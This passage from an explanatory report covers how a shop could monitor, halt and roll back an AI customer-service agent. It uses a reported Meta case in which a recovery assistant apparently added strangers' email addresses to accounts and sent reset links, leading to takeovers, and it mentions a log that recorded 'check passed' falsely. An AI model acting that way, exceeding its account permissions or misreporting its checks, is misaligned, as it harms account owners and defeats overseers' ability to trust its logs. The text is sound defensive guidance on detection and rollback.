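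Counting password resets might not have helped, because 460 more a day could be hard to notice on a service of Instagram's size. Checking the logs for reset links sent to addresses that weren't on the account would have been far more sensitive, because there should be none, so even one is cause for an alarm. This check has to compare each address with those on the account, since relying on a log entry that recorded only "check passed" would repeat the same error.

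It should also ignore addresses added during the same conversation, because some reports said the assistant added the stranger's address first. The shop's rule about resets after address changes would catch this, but it would also flag owners who had lost their old mailbox. A username change right after a reset would be a stronger sign, and more than 3,500 of the affected accounts had one.

If the takeovers had come at a steady rate, an alarm and a shutdown on the second day would have limited them to fewer than 1,000 accounts.

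### False alarms and personal data

Most conversations on a real desk are harmless, which makes even an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. The CXBench judge caught 89% of the faulty runs and wrongly rejected 15% of the good ones. Suppose the shop used it on 1,000 conversations, ten of them faulty. It would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 147, so only one alarm in 17 would be real. At $3 a review, checking them all would cost about $470. (The 15% comes from only 27 runs, so it is a rough guide.)

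Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on AI, warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who run it or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. The shop should send an employee every alarm about a violation that should never happen, such as a refund with no matching log entry, but only a sample of the judge's weaker flags.

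Logs also contain personal data. The refund entry contains a customer's claim that she was in hospital, and thousands of such entries would be valuable to a thief. Nagarajan and colleagues say that ledgers need the same access controls as the conversations they describe. Passwords, one-time codes and access tokens should never go into a log, because anyone who could read the log could use them.

Deleting old personal data would normally break a hash chain. The shop can avoid this by keeping customers' messages in a separate database and putting only a fingerprint of each message in the chain. The fingerprint should include a random value stored with the message, or someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. After the shop deletes the message and the random value, the chain can still be verified, but nobody can read what prompted the refund. The shop therefore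 has to keep messages for as long as it expects to investigate complaints.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

An overnight alarm is useful only if someone can act on it or software automatically stops the affected tool. The person on duty needs the authority to switch off refunds while leaving order lookups running. They should also revoke the agent's credentials for the refund tool and cancel pending refunds, including those an employee has already approved.

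An employee can then find what to undo by searching the log for every call that relied on the same faulty check, which is much faster than waiting for customers to complain. To restore an email address, the shop needs a record of the old one. It also has to log the stranger out and cancel any unused reset links. It can cancel unspent store credit, but it may not be able to recover a refund that has reached a card.

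Detecting an attack cannot undo a disclosure. Meta disabled its recovery tool on the day it discovered the abuse, but the intruders might already have read private messages. Meta wrote in its letter that it did not know what personal information, if any, they had accessed. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General, Meta notified users on 19 June, 19 days after the discovery.

Reversing actions in bulk can also harm honest customers, since some of the resets Meta counted may have come from the accounts' real owners. Meta made everyone affected prove their identity again, which takes a real owner a few minutes. Automatically restoring each account's old email address would have been riskier, because an owner who had lost access to that mailbox would have been locked out again.
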